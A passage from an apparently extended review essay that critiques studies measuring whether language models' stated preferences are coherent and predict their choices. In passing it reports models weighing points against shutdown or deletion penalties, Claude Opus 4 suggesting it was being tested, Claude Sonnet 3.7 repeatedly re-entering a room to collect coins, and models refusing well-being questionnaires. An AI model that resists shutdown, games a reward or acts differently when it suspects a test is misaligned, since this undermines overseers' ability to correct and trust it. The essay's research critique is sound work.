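Many dips also aren't cycles in Mazeika and colleagues' sense, because a cycle would require a fall from above 50% to below it. If a rung beats the comparison statement in 90% of trials and the next rung beats it in 80%, the curve fails, but the model still prefers both rungs.

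The Thurstonian model allows such dips, so a language model could fit Mazeika and colleagues' scale perfectly and still fail the strict test. Suppose the comparison statement has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. A rung with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6 beats it 84% of the time. A better rung, with a mean of 1.1 but a standard deviation of 1.2, beats it only 78% of the time.

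In other cases the test is too easy. A model that always answered A would have a pooled win rate of 50% on every rung, so all 3,000 of its curves would be flat and pass. A model that tossed a fair coin would pass only about 0.2% of the time, although its choices would be just as uninformative. Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the study, but with reasoning, 80.1% of its curves passed and only 58.0% rose reliably, so at least 22% passed without a reliable rise.

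### What the softer measures add

*Incoherent Values?* includes three measures that allow for small dips. One, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, showed a reliable rise in 77% of curves on average. Another fits the closest curve that only rises or only falls, then calculates R², the share of the variation the fitted curve explains. The average R² was 0.93, so most curves came close to a steady trend. But a model that consistently preferred worse rungs would also score well, because the fitted curve can go in either direction.

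The third measure is a prediction test. For each ladder, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 80% of the pairs of rungs and comparison statements, then used it to predict the choices in the rest. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen trial in which the ladder statement won gets a higher prediction than one in which it lost. Random guessing would score 0.5. The average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.66 when they shuffled the rungs, and the difference was reliable for about 95% of ladders.

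These results make it implausible that the models' choices are completely incoherent. Improving an option usually makes models more likely to choose it, and this also holds for pairs that weren't used in the fit. The researchers accept this, but argue that coherence requires getting the full order right, not just showing a trend. That standard is reasonable for an ideal agent, but 20 noisy trials per rung can't establish whether a model meets it.

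The lowest score, 10.1% of curves passed by the base version of GLM-4.5, needs particular caution. The project's website presents it as support for the view that base models contain many possible personas. But the researchers scored this model from its token probabilities, not by counting sampled answers. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so a nearly flat curve will usually contain a tiny dip and fail. The same curve could easily pass if scored by counts out of 20.

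### Ladders written and checked by models

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the feature to vary in each statement and wrote six other versions, making a ladder of seven rungs. Human reviewers found 35 ladders that needed revision, and GPT-5.5 then audited all 146 candidates. GPT-5.5 had to choose the better rung in at least 95% of direct comparisons and put all seven rungs in the right order. A further check was meant to confirm that each step changed only the intended feature.

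That check was much less conclusive than the other two. Only nine of the 146 ladders passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers kept the inconclusive ones unless they failed another check. Passing was hard because GPT-5.5 judged each of a ladder's six steps ten times, and in practice every step needed at least nine clean verdicts. Even a ladder with a 90% chance of a clean verdict each time would pass only about one time in six. Still, for most of the ladders, the audit didn't establish that only one thing varied.

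The middle rung is always Mazeika and colleagues' original sentence, which is often short, while a model wrote the rungs on either side. In the happiness ladder, the rung below the middle describes "a mild, low-key happiness, near the gentlest end" of what the person would ordinarily call being happy. If models tend to choose longer or model-written text, the win rate could fall at the middle rung for reasons unrelated to happiness. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's win rate against the alligator fell at that rung, though one example can't show a pattern.

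Opus 4.6 also scored highest on ladders it had written itself. Its advantage may be real, but ladders written by another model would be a fairer test.

The researchers found the most failures in categories such as religion and personal freedom. Without reasoning, 38% of curves passed for personal freedom, compared with 68% for life and species. They suggest this is because models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. That explanation is plausible, but a single badly built ladder could also account for much of the difference, because there are only three ladders about personal freedom, four about life and species, and one about religion.

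### Giving up points to avoid a penalty

Another way to test consistency is to attach an increasingly severe penalty to an attractive option and see when the model stops choosing it. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt told the model to maximise its points, but added that choosing 3 would bring a penalty with an intensity from 0 (none) to 10. Five versions of the game used different penalties, such as shutdown, deletion or reduced computing capacity, and a sixth instead offered free time for choosing 2.

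The researchers ran each prompt 50 times at every intensity. They counted a model's choices as coherent if the share of its answers that were 3 changed substantially and in only one direction, either gradually or in a sharp jump. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, took the three points until the stated chance of deletion reached 50%.

Only five of the 48 combinations of model and category (10.4%) met this standard. Seventeen more showed what Mikaelson and colleagues call a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none. The paper's introduction reports a figure of 8.3% and seven models, but its results section lists eight models and five coherent combinations.

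The other 90% were not necessarily inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.1 showed no change in four of the six categories, including shutdown and free time. A model that valued points above everything else on offer would produce this result by taking the points every time, which is also what the prompt told it to do. The test would count this as no trade-off, even though the model's preference would be perfectly consistent.

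The weak category also includes some very large changes. In at least eight of its 17 combinations, including GPT-4o's response to capability restrictions, the share of the main choice differed by more than 80 percentage points between the highest and lowest levels. Any reversal between neighbouring intensities ruled out a steady pattern, and with 50 runs per level, chance alone could cause one. As with the ladders, some of the apparent incoherence is due to the strict rule.

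### What each study means by coherence

Mazeika and colleagues consider a model's preferences coherent if its choices within a fixed set of outcomes rarely form cycles and a single scale predicts most of them. Their method averages over noise and treats a model that always answers "A" as indifferent.

*Incoherent Values?* uses a stricter definition of consistency, under which a model's response to one set of reasons should let us predict its response when those reasons get stronger. It argues that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. This objection only partly applies to Mazeika and colleagues, who tested their fit on choices it hadn't used. Those choices still came from the same 500 outcomes, so the test didn't show whether the fit would hold for new versions of them.

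Mikaelson and colleagues instead expect a model with coherent preferences to make trade-offs. In their game, it should give up points when keeping them would have bad enough consequences. A model can rank 500 outcomes without a cycle and still never give up points for anything in the game.

Using the size of the differences between utilities, as researchers do to calculate exchange rates, requires more than a consistent ranking. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested models' estimates of what a person would pay. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a mug, it should also estimate that the person would pay $10 to swap the mug for the lamp. They concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers.

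These were judgments about another person's preferences, so the result doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But it shows why a consistent order isn't enough to support an exchange rate. A model could always value the lamp above the mug and still give incompatible figures for how much more the lamp is worth.

The disagreement about scale is harder to settle because the two main studies tested different generations of models, and only Llama 3.1 8B appears in both. Running the ladders on the other models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, and counting only the dips that cross 50%, would show whether the studies really disagree.

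## Do stated preferences predict what a model does in other settings?

A ranking built from one kind of question is more useful if it also predicts what the model does in other settings. Researchers test this by comparing the model's direct answers with its choices in concrete scenarios, its long written replies, and its behaviour in tasks where acting on a preference means giving something up.

When a model's stated preference doesn't match its choice in a scenario, the model may have learned to give the stated answer without that answer having any bearing on what else it does. Or the scenario may introduce considerations that the original question left out, in which case the two answers may not conflict.

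### General principles and concrete cases

*Alignment Revisited* includes a general question about whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and GPT-4.1 answers yes. In a matching scenario, the model controls a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into another person, and GPT-4.1 chooses to swerve. When swerving would hit two people instead of one, it chooses to stay on course.

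The researchers count this last answer as a deviation, because GPT-4.1 seems to have switched from saving the most lives to avoiding active harm. But the general question was about trading one life for five, not for two. A strict utilitarian would accept both trades, but someone less strict could consistently accept only the first.

The study has 23 general questions and 124 concrete versions of them, about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and a few other subjects. The researchers worded each general question 11 ways and defined the stated preference as the share of answers that favoured a given principle. They defined the revealed preference as the same share across the question's concrete versions. The two shares differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

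With so few answers per question, a model that chose between the two options at random every time would show an average gap of about 20 points. The researchers also varied the concrete versions one detail at a time to find where a model's choice changes, so the size of the gap depends on which details they picked.

The study also reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares, which averaged 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini, and concludes that context affects GPT's internal reasoning more than Gemini's. The divergence is calculated from the same counts of answers, which contain no information about internal reasoning, so it doesn't support that conclusion. It is also unstable when the general answers are nearly unanimous. If the concrete answers split evenly, the study's formula gives 0.24 when 10 of the 11 general answers favour one principle and 1.20 when all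 11 do.

Some of the pairs compare the model's answer about people in general with a choice it makes as a character, rather than two of its own preferences. One general question is whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when they choose a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, and chooses between a better-looking woman and a better-paid one. A model could consistently answer that most people put looks first and that Peter would choose the better-paid woman.

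When GPT-4.1 answered as Peter, it chose the better-looking woman. When it answered as Kate, choosing between men whose looks and incomes matched the women's, it chose the better-paid man. Asked to justify Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and financial stability but never mentioned gender, the new consideration that the changed scenario had introduced.

### When the model can decline to choose

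The researchers dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts required a choice. It did choose in the concrete scenarios. The neutral answers fit the idea of an empty stated answer, since they give us no principle from which to predict the model's choices. But "it depends" is also an accurate answer if those choices vary with the case.

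*Mind the Gap* measures how much such answers affect the comparison. It ranks 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, for each of 24 models. The values come from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. For the stated ranking, the researchers asked each model which of two values should generally take priority. They asked about every pair in both orders, using five templates, and ranked the values by how often each one won.

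For the revealed ranking, the researchers used 3,000 dilemmas written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many cast the model being tested as an AI system in a difficult position, such as monitoring a clinical trial. A language model had labelled the values behind each of the two possible actions. When the tested model picked an action, the researchers counted a win for the values behind it and a loss for the values behind the other. They turned these results into a ranking using Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, and calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings.

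When the models had to choose in both the stated questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two varied widely from model to model and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. Adding "equal" and "depends" options to only the stated questions raised the correlation for most models, and Llama's rose to about 0.7. Adding these options to the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models.

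The rise is possible because the researchers leave neutral answers out of the ranking. Suppose a model favours privacy over three other values and has no preference between privacy and each of the remaining 12. If it has to choose and picks option A whenever it has no preference, privacy wins half of those 12 comparisons, because each pair is asked in both orders. Its win rate is (3 + 6) / 15, or 60%, below a value that wins ten comparisons and loses five. If the model can answer "equal", the 12 comparisons are excluded and privacy rises to the top with a win rate of 100%.

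*Mind the Gap* describes this as filtering out weak preferences. The better match with the dilemmas supports that description, because a ranking based on accidents of position shouldn't predict them better. But privacy's first place in the example depends on only three comparisons, and another value might belong there instead. Some of the improvement in the match may also come from differences in wording, because the fully forced version reproduces an earlier study's protocol, whose questions were less uniform.

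The correlation's fall to zero is weak evidence that a model's stated values have no influence on its choices, because the correlation may rest on few answers. The researchers excluded a model only if its neutral rate was above 99%. A model that gave neutral answers to 98% of the dilemmas would be included, but only 60 dilemmas would be left to rank 16 values, and those 60 may be unusual.

More capable models had better-matching rankings when the study allowed neutral answers only in the stated questions (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), but there was no reliable relationship when both parts used forced choices.

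The researchers ran everything at temperature 0, so these results can't show how often a model would give the same answer if it were sampled repeatedly on the same prompt. Each pair of values gets ten answers, one for each combination of template and order, which show how consistent the choice is when the wording and order change.

The neutral rates have the same limitation. A model that answers "depends" in 51% of runs on every question at temperature 1 could have a neutral rate of 100% at temperature 0. Repeated runs at temperature 1 would show that it takes a side almost half the time.

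### Short decisions and long arguments

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested whether a model's short decisions and long replies imply the same values. They ran base and post-trained versions of five small open models (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2 and OLMo, with 7 to 9 billion parameters) on 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food without asking.

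In the short format, the model picks one of two actions. In the long format, it writes 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that most reflect its own values. GPT-4o then labels each argument with values from a list of 301, and values that tend to appear earlier score higher.

The scores from the two formats correlated only weakly, though post-training modestly strengthened the correlation. Among the long replies, scores from those with five arguments matched poorly with scores from those with 10 or 20, while the scores from 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other.

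Either format could count as the stated preference here. The long reply is arguably the more direct statement, because the prompt asks the model to order its arguments by its own values, whereas the short decision only implies those values.

Noise could account for part of the mismatch. If two repeats of the short format correlated at 0.6 and two repeats of the long format at 0.5, the expected correlation between the formats would be at most √(0.6 × 0.5), or 0.55, even if the underlying values were identical. Nair and Wang checked the long format by sampling it ten times at temperature 0.9. OLMo's rankings were inconsistent even between those samples, so the poor match between its results in the two formats is weak evidence of a change in values.

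The scoring is also a problem, because a value's score depends partly on how many other values the dataset lists beside it. For the short decisions, Nair and Wang used TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates players in team games. Each value is a player with a starting score of 25, each action is a team, and a team's strength is the sum of its players' scores. In their worked example, a model first picks an action backed by five values over one backed by two. TrueSkill predicts a win for the larger team, so the winners gain only 0.013 points each. The model then picks three values over four, against the prediction, and the winners gain about 4.5 points each.

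In the long format, a value's average position is calculated only from the replies that mention it. So a value that a model raises in just one reply, in the first argument, outranks one that it raises second in every reply. The weak correlation is good evidence that researchers can't substitute one format for the other, but less convincing evidence that a model's values change with the length of its reply.

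### Choices that change what happens next

The scenarios in these studies are also prompts. When GPT-4.1 chooses to swerve, it outputs the letter A and does not control a car. Wang and colleagues object to this kind of hypothetical choice, and the answer could fairly be called a second stated preference, given in response to a more detailed question.

Tagliabue and Dung come closer to observing behaviour, because the room a model enters in their virtual environment determines which letters it can read next. When asked what they would most like to talk about, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 most often mentioned consciousness, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned AI. One of the four rooms held 20 letters on the model's favourite topics. Each model previewed every room before choosing, and the theme of each room changed between sessions.

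Each model had ten sessions under each of three conditions. In the first, it could move freely. In the second, after reading four letters, it had to pay 20 coins to enter the favourite-topics room but only 2 to enter the room of disparaging letters. In the third, it instead earned 2 coins for entering the favourite-topics room and 20 for entering the disparaging one. The table gives the average number of letters read per session, first from the favourite-topics room and then from the disparaging one.

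| Model | Free movement | Favourite room costs most | Disparaging room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

When movement was free, stated topic preferences predicted the choices of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 well, but Sonnet 3.7 divided its reading almost evenly among the topics. Sonnet 4's preference nearly disappeared when the model had to pay, and reversed when the disparaging letters earned more.

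Tagliabue and Dung conclude that Opus 4 still preferred its own topics when the other room paid ten times as much. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the figures appear to cover whole sessions, including the four letters the model read before it was told about the coins. Opus 4 started in its favourite room in 60% of the reward sessions, so those early letters could explain much of its average of 3.6. Counting only the later letters would be a fairer test.

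The coins were also an odd incentive. Nobody told the models what they were for. In the cost condition, a model got 200 coins and could read everything in a room after paying once, so it could easily afford its favourite room. In the reward condition, models earned coins by entering a room, whether or not they read anything. Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered and left the disparaging room, collecting an average of 1,150 coins, but this may show only that it treated a rising score as its goal.

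The alternatives to the favourite room were coding problems, repetitive chores and insults, and a model might choose almost any open-ended discussion over those. Giving Opus 4 the letters written for Sonnet 3.7 would help to show whether Opus 4's own stated topics affect its choice.

A simulated environment can also look like a test to the model. In pilot sessions with different disparaging letters, Opus 4 often suggested that someone was testing its reasoning or ethics. It didn't do so in the main experiment, but that doesn't show that it treated the rooms as real.

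### A developer's own tests

Anthropic published its first model welfare assessment in the system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and it has continued the practice. The blogger thezvi found few surprises in the assessment of the recent Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

*Task Preferences*, a summary of part of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic measures which tasks a model favours. The model chooses between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 synthetic ones, and Anthropic looks for features that predict its choices. For all the models tested, the best predictors were a judge's ratings of how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview's choices had the strongest correlation with difficulty, and it was the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that involved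 more autonomy.

When a model picks one of two tasks, it is only stating a preference unless it then has to do the task, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic also trains Claude to be helpful and harmless, so choices that favor helpfulness and harmlessness may only reflect what Claude has learned to approve of.

The assessment of Mythos Preview also uses interviews and emotion probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents concepts such as fear or joy. *Model Welfare*, another page of the same summary, reports that the model's expressed preferences correlated with the probe readings. This is useful because the readings don't depend on how the model words its answers, but it doesn't test whether what the model says in an interview matches the tasks it picks.

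Claude can now make at least one real choice, which is to end a harmful conversation. According to Flora (2026), in *Cos'è il "benessere dei modelli" e perché Anthropic vieta di maltrattare Claude*, Opus 4 tended to end such conversations when simulated tests gave it the option, and Anthropic added that ability to the Claude app in August 2025. Researchers with access to the logs could ask a model which conversations it would end and compare its answers with those it actually ends.

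### Telling an empty answer from a different question

If a model's stated answer reflects no underlying preference, it should fail to predict the model's choices even in scenarios that add nothing relevant. If a scenario changes the model's choice by introducing a new consideration, adding that consideration to the general question should change the stated answer too.

Suppose a model says in 90% of runs that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, but in a driving scenario it chooses to swerve into two people to save five in only 30%. A researcher could repeat the general question with two lives in place of one. If the share of yes answers falls to 35%, the second life explains most of the gap, and the original answers were compatible. If it stays at 90%, the second life doesn't explain the gap. The general answer may then have no bearing on what the model chooses, or the model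 may be reacting to something else in the scenario, such as being in control of the car. The answer format could also matter, because the general question takes yes or no and the scenario takes A or B. Using the same format for both would rule that out.

Training can make a model's statements about itself uninformative. When Tagliabue and Dung looked for models to take a well-being questionnaire, most of the commercial models they tried refused up to 80% to 100% of the time, which they attribute to training against emotional or introspective language. They point out that a model rewarded for denying feelings will deny them whether or not it has any, and that a model trained to say it suffers would be no more believable.

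The results for Llama 3.1 405B suggest that other stated preferences can help predict a model's choices. The correlation of 0.7 between its stated values and its choices in the dilemmas would be surprising if the two were unrelated. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 0.9 if we treat the 16 values as a sample from a larger set.

A model might also hold the priorities it states but fail to apply them. *Mind the Gap* tested this by putting each model's stated ranking in the system prompt, with an instruction to always follow the higher-ranked value, and running the dilemmas again. The match between the stated ranking and the model's choices improved for a few models but got worse for many, including the Claude models. The mismatch is therefore unlikely to occur simply because models fail to recall their ranking.

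But the stated rankings could still be meaningful. A list of 16 priorities may be hard to follow, and *Mind the Gap* cites earlier work in which a similar prompt helped by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. The model also isn't shown the labels used for scoring. If it treats a dilemma as a question of truthfulness and the label is privacy, it can follow its own ranking and still score worse.
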